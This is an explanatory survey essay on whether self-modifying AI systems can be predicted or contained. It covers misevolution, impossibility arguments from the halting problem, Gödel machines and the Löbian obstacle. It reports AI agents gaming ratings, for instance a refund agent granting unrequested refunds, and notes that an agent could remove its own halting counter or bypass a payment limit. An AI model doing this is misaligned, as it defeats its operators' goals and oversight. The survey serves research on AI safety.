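# Whether the behaviour of self-modifying AI systems can be predicted, and how this could be tested

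## What self-modification is and what predicting it would mean

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own model weights, its stored memory, the tools it calls, or the code that organises its work. The older practice is to train a model and freeze it before release, so that testers examine the same model that people will use. A self-modifying system may replace the tested version within a week. It is an open question how much anyone can predict about the later versions, especially whether they will keep doing what the designers want.

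A customer service agent shows the difficulty on a small scale. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on a large language model that keeps records of its past conversations and customers' ratings, and consults them when a new customer writes. Refunds and high ratings occur together in the records, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who have not asked for one. When the researchers simulated such an agent, the behaviour appeared, judging from its logs, to come from a single incident in which it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

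Two accounts describe much the same thing happening at real companies. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services firm Kyndryl, describes an agent that a customer persuaded to give a refund. The customer then posted a glowing review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, attributes a similar story to an IBM vice president. This evidence is anecdotal, since the company is unnamed and both accounts may well concern the same agent.

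An engineer who knew that the agent stored ratings next to actions might have guessed that it would drift towards refunds, since customers like getting their money back. The engineer would have had little chance of predicting which conversation would start the drift, or how the agent would word its first unprompted offer. To predict whether the agent would still be serving the company, the engineer would also have needed to know what the company wanted, which the ratings did not record.

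### The update rule

Shao and colleagues put changes of this kind into one line. An agent has four components that can change, which they write together as θ: the language model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, meaning the arrangement of steps by which one or more agents get through a job. The agent works on a task and leaves a record τ of the situations it met and the actions it took. Feedback r then arrives, from a customer, from a test, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The update rule is

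θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

or, in words: new components = f(old components, what the agent did, feedback). Over a series of tasks this becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), and each version is the starting point for the next.

In the refund case, f only adds the latest conversation and its rating to the memory, leaving the model, tools and workflow unchanged. This still changes the agent's behaviour, because the agent reads its memory before it answers. Inspecting only the weights would not reveal the modification.

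The other three components, the model, the tools and the workflow, can also change. Absolute-Zero, one of the methods that the paper examines, changes the model by having it invent coding tasks, attempt them and train on the results. An agent changes its tools when it writes a script for unpacking archives and keeps it for later jobs, or when it takes a program from a public repository. AFlow, a system for improving workflows, searches many possible arrangements of steps, written as code, and uses the results of running them to guide the search.

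An AI system can get better results without modifying itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule but also requires that the change come from the agent's own experience, that it persist and alter how the agent acts, and that the agent do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. It treats the last condition as a matter of degree, since full self-modification without human intervention is still more a goal than the norm. Persistence matters most for prediction. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state during use from methods that only use more computation on an answer, such as sampling many attempts and taking the most common one. The extra computation normally leaves no trace after the answer is given. A model that reasons for an hour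 has therefore not modified itself unless it saves its conclusions, for example to a file that it will read the next day.

Designers look for a rule f that maximises the total of some score u(τ, r) over many tasks, where u usually measures performance. Their goals affect the choice of f only as far as u captures them. Where u leaves something out, the system can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In the refund agent's case, the company wanted satisfied customers within its refund policy, but the rating covered only satisfaction. Shao and colleagues give another example, a medical agent whose memory favours reassurance and which suggests deep breathing to a user who has been shot.

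Misevolution, the paper's term, is broader. It covers any self-modification that leads to unintended behaviour that is harmful or unwanted, often without any gaming of a score. For example, the agent with the archive script may have written a legitimate, useful tool that contains a security hole, then kept reusing it where the hole is dangerous.

### Who edits the editor

The editor is whatever proposes the changes. It may be a model or an ordinary program, and it may itself be fixed or open to change. In the refund case, it is a fixed routine that stores conversations. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that is common for improving prompts, the standing instructions a model works from. People write the improvement algorithm, and its code does not change while the agent learns.

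The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent and lets it rewrite its own code. It tests each new variant and keeps an archive of them to build on. Since the same agent solves the coding tasks and edits the code, getting better at coding also makes it better at modifying itself. But the agent can't change one handwritten step, which looks over past results and decides what the agent should work on next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes modifications into a single program, which may rewrite either. If a second editor had been added to supervise the first instead, somebody would have had to improve the second one.

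A lot stays fixed even in this system. The weights of the underlying language model are frozen, the tasks and evaluation procedure do not change, and in the main experiments a handwritten procedure picks which version to build on next. Zhang and colleagues add that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

When the editor itself can change, the update rule becomes θᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), where the index on f shows that the editor may differ from one generation to the next. A generation is one round of proposing, testing and adopting or rejecting a modification. This is recursive self-improvement, meaning self-modification that also changes how later modifications are proposed, tested or chosen. Despite the name, the result may not be an improvement. A forecaster can run a fixed editor a hundred times from the same starting version and see what kinds of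 change it tends to make. If the editor can change, those trials describe an editor that may be gone by the tenth generation. Forecasting can still be hard when the editor is fixed, as it was for the refund agent.

### Four things to predict, and how far ahead

A forecaster who knows both the editor and the starting version could try to predict any of four things. The narrowest is the agent's exact next action, such as the words of its reply to the next customer. The second is its score on a task, here its average rating next month. The third is whether a stated property still holds, such as whether the agent still turns down refunds outside the policy or still refuses harmful requests. The fourth is whether the agent still serves its designers' goals.

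A system can satisfy a stated property without meeting its designers' goals. A forecaster who predicted that the refund agent's ratings would rise might have been right about the score while the company lost money. A stated property is easier to work with than the designers' goals because somebody has already written it down in a form that a test can check, but it covers only the part of those goals that somebody thought to include.

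Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), make a related distinction between predicting what a system does and predicting its "validity", their term for measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need to foresee every turn of the wheel. An average success rate is not enough to predict whether a particular trip will be safe. The paper describes six hypothetical cars, each with an expected success rate of 62.5%. For some of them, failures depend on how winding or foggy the road is, and a simple formula can forecast the outcome of each trip. For two others, no simple formula based on those features works, so passengers can predict much less about a given trip.

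A system can also be predictable and behave badly. The same paper considers a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments. If it always chose a wrong department, it would be exactly as predictable as one that always chose the right one. A self-modifying agent that reliably lost its caution by the tenth generation would be predictable too, and the prediction would be useful because its owners could stop the modifications at the ninth.

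A prediction also needs a horizon. Zhou and colleagues write the general problem as p(Vₜ₊ₕ | H≤ₜ), the probability of an outcome V at a time h steps ahead, given the history H up to now. For a self-modifying system, h might be one generation or a hundred, and these are very different tasks. Suppose each generation carried an independent 1% risk of destroying some property. The property would survive one generation with probability 0.99, but a hundred generations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Even this calculation understates the difficulty, because it holds the risk at 1%. In a lineage (the sequence of versions descended from one starting system), every change alters the system that will undergo the next change, so the risk can change too.

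Finally, a prediction needs an allowed error, which covers both how far the measured quantity may stray and how often the forecast itself may fail. An example of a usable prediction is that after twenty generations the agent will still refuse at least 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests, with forecasts of this kind coming true nine times in ten. "The agent will remain safe" could never be shown to be false, because it has no horizon, measure or allowed error.

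### Unknown moves, known results

It is sometimes possible to predict the outcome of a system's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Chess is the standard example. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it can mean to believe that Garry Kasparov is a brilliant player if one has no idea what he will play. A weak player can only guess the best move that he himself can see, so he makes the same guess for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. His belief instead affects the result he predicts, which is that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) observe in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that the programmers of Deep Blue had to give up predicting its particular moves in order to make it play better than people. They could still expect it to play for a win.

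So someone who can't predict the moves may still be able to predict the outcome. But that prediction relies on special features of chess. Kasparov wants to win throughout the game, the rules define winning, and he has a long record against other players. (Against an equal, the result would be about as hard to predict as the moves.) A self-modifying agent may keep none of these fixed. The refund agent began by applying a policy and ended by pleasing customers, so a forecast that assumed its original aim would have been wrong however skilful the agent was.

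### Scoring a forecast

To find out whether anyone can predict such systems, researchers need a way to mark forecasts against events. A common one is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here fₜ is the forecast, oₜ the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 that an agent will still refuse harmful requests after its next update, and 0.6 that its coding score will rise. The agent still refuses, but its coding score does not rise. The gaps are 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, their squares are 0.01 and 0.36, and the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.185. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

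The score rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who claims certainty can expect 0.30. If the outcome is truly random to that degree, no amount of insight can bring the expected score below 0.21.

A low score can also mislead. If 95% of updates leave some property intact, someone who knows only that rate and always forecasts 0.95 will score about 0.05. A forecaster of self-modification has to beat this kind of baseline before a low score is much evidence of skill.

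Zhou and colleagues use scores of this sort to define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor from a given family can reach within a given budget. By this definition, a system's unpredictability always depends on the predictor's information and computing power.

### Four answers on offer

Some people hold that predicting the behaviour of self-modifying AI systems is impossible in principle. They cite proofs from the theory of computation that no general method can determine what every possible program will do, and argue that these proofs apply to a system free to rewrite its own program.

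Another idea is that proof can provide guarantees that observation cannot. The system would adopt a modification only after proving that it is beneficial or that it preserves some stated property. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Zhang and colleagues describe such approaches as still impractical in real-world settings.

A third view is that there is no general answer to whether self-modifying systems are predictable. Some are predictable in some respects, and people have to watch them to find out which. The framework of Zhou and colleagues fits this view because it makes predictability depend on the problem, the system, the outcome being predicted and the means available to the predictor.

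The fourth answer is that observation is necessary but probably not sufficient. The case that matters most is a system with abilities or access that no earlier version had, and nobody can safely try that case beforehand. Good behaviour in all the earlier trials would therefore not establish how that system would behave.

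## Arguments that prediction is impossible in principle

Arguments that self-modifying systems are impossible to predict often start from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can solve this problem for every program and input.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". If the programmer gives D its own text, D does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about D. But H was assumed to be right about every program, so H cannot exist.

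Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem establishes that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, nobody can write a program that always determines correctly whether another program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's text, since that isn't behaviour.

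### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine a control program that blocks the AI whenever running it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The control program would need a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R will harm people when it receives input D. To show that no such procedure exists, they describe an agent that does two things:

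1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm people.

Program T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself. The agent does harm only in step 2, which it reaches if and only if T stops on input I. Applying the Harm procedure to this agent would therefore show whether T stops. Since T could be any program and I any input, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

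Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose, for example, that T checks these even numbers in order and stops at the first exception. The agent will then harm people only if the conjecture is false, so a procedure that could always classify such agents would settle the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this limit from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program that a computer can run, and that its input is as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible. But they grant that people can tell whether many programs will halt, and that engineers who accept approximate answers might reduce the error rate as far as they like, though never to zero. They also observe that people use their phones even though billions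 of programs run on connected computers without any formal proof of safety. The theorem therefore does not rule out forecasts that allow some error.

### Particular programs

The best reply is that nobody needs to predict every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise deal with particular programs, which they can write in ways that are easier to check. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that powerful AI systems can't be contained, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

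The two-step agent is an example. A reviewer who read its text would reject it because of the second step, without knowing anything about T. The agent might be harmless, but rejecting it would be a safe mistake. The control program that Alfonseca and colleagues rule out may not make that mistake, because it must let every harmless program run. Validation (the tests that a modified version must pass before adoption) can be more cautious. It can reject every modification that it can't confirm is harmless, although this would lose some improvements. It is difficult to find a cautious test that still approves enough modifications to be useful.

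Alfonseca and colleagues consider the idea of restricting the programs an AI can run. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of a program against a specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within such limits. CSER answers that the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, so the AI needn't run arbitrary programs. A person can also carry out any program by following its steps with pencil and paper, but few would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a later paper, again derives unpredictable behaviour from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, for any AI model that is powerful enough. The same answer applies, because many programs are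 easy to predict even though the language they are written in can express every possible program.

Restricting what code a self-modifying system may write will make it more predictable, but possibly less useful. An agent that rewrites its own code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, benefits from trying programs that nobody listed in advance.

### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose one such restriction. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI does what its designers intend, but argue that designers could start from a few components and operations proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Designers could also ensure that the system always stops.

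An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and examine each output. A method that takes less computation is to attach a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output, and to replace every rejected output with a harmless default. No rejected output then reaches the outside world, even if nobody understands the network.

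The guarantee can disappear once the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system to halt after a set number of steps. The counter would have to be out of a self-modifying agent's reach, since an agent that can edit its own workflow might remove it. Melo and colleagues stress that a system can be checkable and still fail the check. Somebody also has to write the judge, which for the refund agent would mean spelling out what the company wanted.

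All physical computers have finite memory, so in one sense they are all checkable. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs without new input, then after that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and will repeat the same cycle forever. The obstacle for a particular machine is therefore the amount of computation required, which is enormous. Even a message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, a number with 241 digits. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer in this way takes a much larger computer, and checking that one takes a larger one still.

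*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the impossibility results still hold for finite hardware. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no method can decide, for every formula of a standard logical language, whether some finite structure satisfies it. But the theorem allows finite structures of any size, whereas a computer with a fixed amount of memory limits the size, so the check would eventually end, though only after an extremely long time.

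The same preprint argues that no method can decide whether a system will remain safe when it modifies itself. This is again a claim about systems in general. A fixed program can do anything a self-modifying program can, by storing the changing code as data and running it. Turing's and Rice's theorems therefore already apply to self-modifying programs, and so does the reply that a particular program's behaviour may still be predictable.

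### Systems smarter than the forecaster

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives his own argument, which doesn't depend on the halting problem. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know the objectives. He then offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

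The step from predicting a system's decisions to being as intelligent as the system is open to doubt. Someone who ran an exact copy of the system on another computer, with the same inputs, might learn its decisions without being able to work them out alone. (Yampolskiy could answer that the copy, not the person, made the predictions.) The proof also requires the person to predict every decision, because anyone might foresee an obvious one. It covers only systems more intelligent than any person, so it doesn't apply to the refund agent.

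Even if the proof is sound, its conclusion is only about actions. Concluding that people also can't foresee whether a goal will be served requires the further premise that nobody can know the outcome without knowing the steps. Yampolskiy's own examples, including Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero, count against this premise, because their developers could foresee that the programs would try to win, but not which moves they would make.

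The same is true of a simple safeguard. Suppose the refund agent can pay customers only through a fixed program that blocks any payment above 50 dollars. Even if the agent is cleverer than everyone at the company, the company can predict that no single refund will exceed 50 dollars, as long as the agent can't alter the program or find another way to pay. The company doesn't need to foresee any particular refund to make this prediction.

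Yampolskiy offers one argument that links actions to goals. Many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, he writes, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. If designers also care how the system reaches its stated objective, it isn't enough to know that it will get there. This is a good reason to expect that forecasting whether designers' goals will be met will be hard, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

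His discussion of Vinge's Principle bears more directly on self-modification. The principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, says that a lesser intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one. An agent that designs a more capable successor, or improves its own code, therefore has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it must rely on some general property of the design. Theorems meant to establish such a property need assumptions of their own.

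Yampolskiy concedes that unpredictability in his sense doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser automaton could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these, without the small-scale details. Yampolskiy concludes that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible, but that people can strive for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design. This is compatible with most of what his critics would say about prediction, but his claim about 100% safety still needs the missing premise about outcomes.

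### Effects that no controller tracks

Remmelt Ellen (2023) bases his argument on evolution in *The Control Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong that credits its reasoning to Forrest Landry. He considers machinery that learns, and makes and replaces its own parts without human help. To keep such machinery safe, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with some standard, and correct the course. Each step misses something, and Ellen holds that the losses multiply. To take an invented figure, if each step dealt with 90% of the effects that matter, all five together would deal with 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

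Some of the remaining effects feed back on the machinery. Parts and code whose side effects help them last or get copied will become more common, whether or not anybody planned it. Ellen thinks this selection would gradually push the surroundings towards the conditions machines need, which differ from those people need. Chip production, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400 °C. He thinks error correction doesn't solve the problem, because it removes only the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread. He concludes that such machinery would necessarily cause human extinction. As Ellen states, the post includes no formal derivation.

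His point about error correction also applies to much simpler systems. Suppose that 1% of proposed modifications are harmful, and that validation catches 90% of these while passing all the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 990 harmless modifications and one harmful one will pass. After 100 adopted modifications, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10%. Repeating the same tests may not help, since the harmful modification has already passed them. So imperfect validation lets risk build up over a lineage, but this doesn't show that adequate validation is impossible.

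In a comment on the post, Mitchell Porter restated Ellen's position as two universal claims: that evolutionary feedback necessarily overwhelms every self-maintaining control system, and that no self-modifying learning system can guarantee anything about its future decision-making. Porter wrote that he didn't see the argument for impossibility. In his view, whether an intelligent system can manage its surroundings depends on the system and its world, and he thought it would be easy to construct toy worlds where both claims are false. He asked what about the real world would make the problem intractable for every possible mind.

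Ellen welcomed the paraphrase but rejected the objection. He answered that control and evolution both work through feedback, but on very different scales. A controller has limited sensors, computing power and means of acting, while selection can operate through any physical effect that the parts have on their surroundings. However intelligent the controller is, it can intervene in only a tiny portion of these effects. He added that anyone who wants to refute him must show that the machinery could model the forces of selection inside its own hardware.

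Porter had also suggested massively redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. Ellen replied that redundancy works for aircraft software, where engineers know what they have to protect and conditions are stable enough. Machinery that keeps reconfiguring itself, Ellen argued, would come to work in ways the original safeguards didn't cover.

Ellen reported in the same thread that another reader found his claim about evolutionary pressure more asserted than proven, which seems right. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C while tracking almost nothing about the air in it. Ellen himself writes that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control necessary, and counting the effects a controller misses doesn't answer it. Selection also needs copies that differ from one another. If the machinery compared each copy of its code with the original and discarded those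 that didn't match, selection would have less variation to act on, although hardware would still wear out and learning would still produce new code.

In the discussion of *The Control Problem* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that a powerful agent with the right goals would steer events deliberately rather than leave them to selection. Ellen replied that this assumes an ability that, according to his post, no such agent could have. Both sides assume an answer to the disputed question of whether such an agent could steer events in this way.

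### A controller with a thousand programs

A toy world of the kind Porter had in mind is easy to build. Suppose a controller can choose among 1,000 programs for handling refund requests, but can't alter the programs or add new ones. Engineers have already proved that, for every permitted input, each program stops within a minute and never pays more than 50 dollars. The controller, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, learns from experience and may switch programs at the end of each day.

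This system will never pay a refund above 50 dollars, because it starts with a program on the list and can switch only to other programs on the list, all of which obey the limit. The engineers had to check only 1,000 programs, even though the controller could choose any of 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences of programs over 100 switches.

The 50-dollar limit would hold even if the controller's choices were undecidable. Suppose the controller has unlimited memory, runs some program T a little further each day, and switches to program 7 only if T stops. No general method can determine, for every T, whether such a controller will ever use program 7, but the limit holds whether it does or not.

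Porter is therefore right that the universal claim about self-modifying learning systems is false. Ellen could fairly answer that this controller is nothing like self-sufficient machinery, since people maintain its computer and keep the list from changing. The guarantee is also narrow, because the controller could still issue thousands of needless 49-dollar refunds. Checking each program separately can also miss problems that arise only from switching between them. Two programs might each allow one refund per customer but keep separate records, so a controller that alternated between them could pay the same customer twice. To rule this out, the engineers would also have to check what the programs pass on to one another.

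If the controller could write a new program and add it to the list, something would have to check that program too. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program the controller might write, but it allows one that approves only programs of some easily verified kind and rejects the rest. Each class of self-modifying system raises the separate questions of whether such a checker is practical and whether the programs it approves work well. The impossibility arguments don't settle either question for agents built on large language models.

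## What can be proved about self-modifying agents, and on what assumptions

A checker that approves only some modifications needs a rule for choosing them, and the strictest rule is to require a mathematical proof. Such a proof starts from assumptions about the agent, its surroundings and the changes it can make. The conclusion is certain if these assumptions are true, but we can only find out whether they are true of a real system by observing it.

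### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world. The other searches for rewrites of the machine's code, including the search program itself, and for proofs that those rewrites are useful. The designers supply axioms about the hardware, the initial code and the environment, and a utility function u, which is typically the expected total of future rewards:

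u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward at each step and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine adopts a rewrite only after deriving from the axioms that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite adopted in this way is globally optimal, meaning that adopting it is worth more than continuing to search for a better one. The proof is short because the option to keep searching already includes every rewrite the search might find later.

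The machine judges all rewrites by its current utility function, u, including rewrites of u itself. It would therefore replace u only if it could prove that doing so would increase u. Any guarantee that the machine keeps its goals depends on its axioms about the environment. The theorem requires these axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false.

Suppose a company built its refund agent as a Gödel machine and defined u as the expected total of customer ratings. To prove that generous refunds raise u, the machine would need an axiom about customers, for example that at least 90% of those who receive a refund give five stars. Only records of real customers could support this axiom. If it were true, the machine might correctly prove that it should give away more money, which is not what the company wanted.

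Some proofs would be easy to find. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to install. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must reject some good rewrites because it can't prove they are good. It must also reject those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists.

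In machine learning, however, people nearly always adopt changes without proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining a model of a complex learning system from which a proof could start. No known axioms imply that a new training method will make a particular neural network better at its job, so engineers try it and measure the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise replaces proofs with tests.

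### Whether an agent would keep its goals

An agent with a goal has a reason not to change it, since its later versions would then pursue something else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use next.

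The result depends on how the agent values the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it gains by adopting one that gives everything full marks. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee that a modification will alter its later behaviour, and may change its goals by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees this and judges the consequences by its present utility function. For a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy π*, the theorem gives

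Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π*(h))

for every time t and every history h that the agent reaches. Here πₜ is the policy in force at time t, and Q is the expected value of an action by the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself, but each later version does as well by the original standard as the unmodified agent would have done.

The theorem assumes that the agent is perfectly rational from the start. It also assumes that the environment responds to what the agent does in the world and not to the modification itself. The second assumption would fail if a company shut down an agent whenever it found an edit in the code.

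Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed the first assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They considered agents with slightly wrong goals, a slightly wrong model of the world or the wrong discount rate for future rewards, and found that the resulting harm doesn't grow over time. But if an agent sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best one, the harm can grow exponentially.

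This happens because the agent discounts future rewards. If it multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each step of delay, a loss of L that begins t steps from now counts as only γᵗL today. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best may therefore accept a modification that causes a loss of ε/γᵗ starting t steps later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss after 40 steps is 0.01/0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.68. Without self-modification, the agent would choose afresh at each step and stay within 0.01 of the best. The loss of 0.68 is a worst case, and an agent whose small errors were random might do much better. To apply either theorem to a real system, researchers would have to measure how it errs. The refund agent doesn't fit the model, since it has no explicit utility function to protect.

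Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, allows goals to change and looks for conditions under which they settle down. Let F be the function that turns one version of the system, goals included, into the next, and let d measure how far apart two versions are. F is a contraction if, for some c below 1,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

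for all versions x and y. A standard theorem then shows that repeated modification converges to a single fixed point x* = F(x*), after which nothing changes. The total distance travelled is at most d(x, F(x))/(1 − c). If c is 0.9, the system will never move more than ten times as far as its first modification took it. This would be a remarkable forecast to have after one generation.

Knowing c is difficult because it has to hold for every pair of versions, including those that nobody has built. A stable system also may not keep its original goals. A contraction has only one fixed point, so two systems that start with different goals and share the same F will end with the same goals. The designers' choice of starting goals will have no lasting effect unless F favours them. Goertzel proposes to build in this preference through "metagoals", goals about how goals should change, and acknowledges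 that the paper's proofs are only sketches.

### Trusting a successor

Vinge's Principle implies that an agent has to approve a more capable successor on general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in their 2015 paper of that name. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found an obstacle to it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

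In one thought experiment, an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have proved each of them safe in T. To conclude from this that an action will be safe, the agent must also prove, in T, that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe.

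Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this is nearly always impossible. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem is:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a claim only if it can already prove the claim.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P, and reason inside T:

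1. Suppose that L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that L has one.
2. L states that P follows if L has a proof, so T can prove P as well.
3. By the assumption, P is then true.

These steps show that if L has a proof, then P. That is what L states, so T has now proved L. T can also prove that L has a proof, and P follows.

The agent could therefore approve the successor's actions only by proving each of them safe in advance, but it wanted a successor because it couldn't do this. One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker system. An agent using a system T₁₀₀ might have an axiom that everything T₉₉ proves is true, which would let it trust a successor that uses T₉₉. But each generation would need a weaker system than the last, and after a hundred generations the agent could no longer trust a successor in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored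 several ways to avoid this limit and found only partial solutions.

The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber points out that any proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. He is right, but Löb's theorem suggests that such a proof will be hard to find if it depends on trusting later proofs in the same system.

Löb's theorem leaves open whether people can trust a self-modifying system. Engineers can reason in a stronger formal system than the agent's, and they can accept good evidence instead of proof. Fallenstein and Soares treat formal logic as a simplified setting for studying a problem that real agents would face under uncertainty. An agent built on a large language model proves nothing about its next version, so its unpredictability has causes other than Löb's theorem. Even if the problem posed by the theorem were completely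 solved, someone would still have to check that the actions T classes as safe are safe in the world.

### Keeping the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask whether a self-modifying agent can still learn reliably from data. Their answer depends on the range of rules the agent can learn. They measure this range by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way.

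The class of rules "refund any purchase below x dollars" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single purchase, one value of x gives a refund and another refuses it, but no value refunds a 20-dollar purchase and refuses a 10-dollar one. Adding a lower limit to the rule raises the dimension to 2. If a class has a dimension of 1,000, there is some set of 1,000 examples for which the class contains a perfect rule however the examples are labelled, even by coin toss. A good fit to that many past cases is therefore weak evidence about future ones.

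A class is learnable, in the sense that Wang and colleagues use, if some finite number of examples is enough to reach any chosen accuracy with any chosen confidence, whatever the source of the data. A self-modifying agent may change the class it learns from. Their theorem is that learnability survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞

where H′ ranges over all the classes that the agent could reach under its rule for accepting modifications, and sup means the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If such a limit exists, one sample size will do for every reachable class. If there is no limit, then for any sample size the agent can reach a class that needs more.

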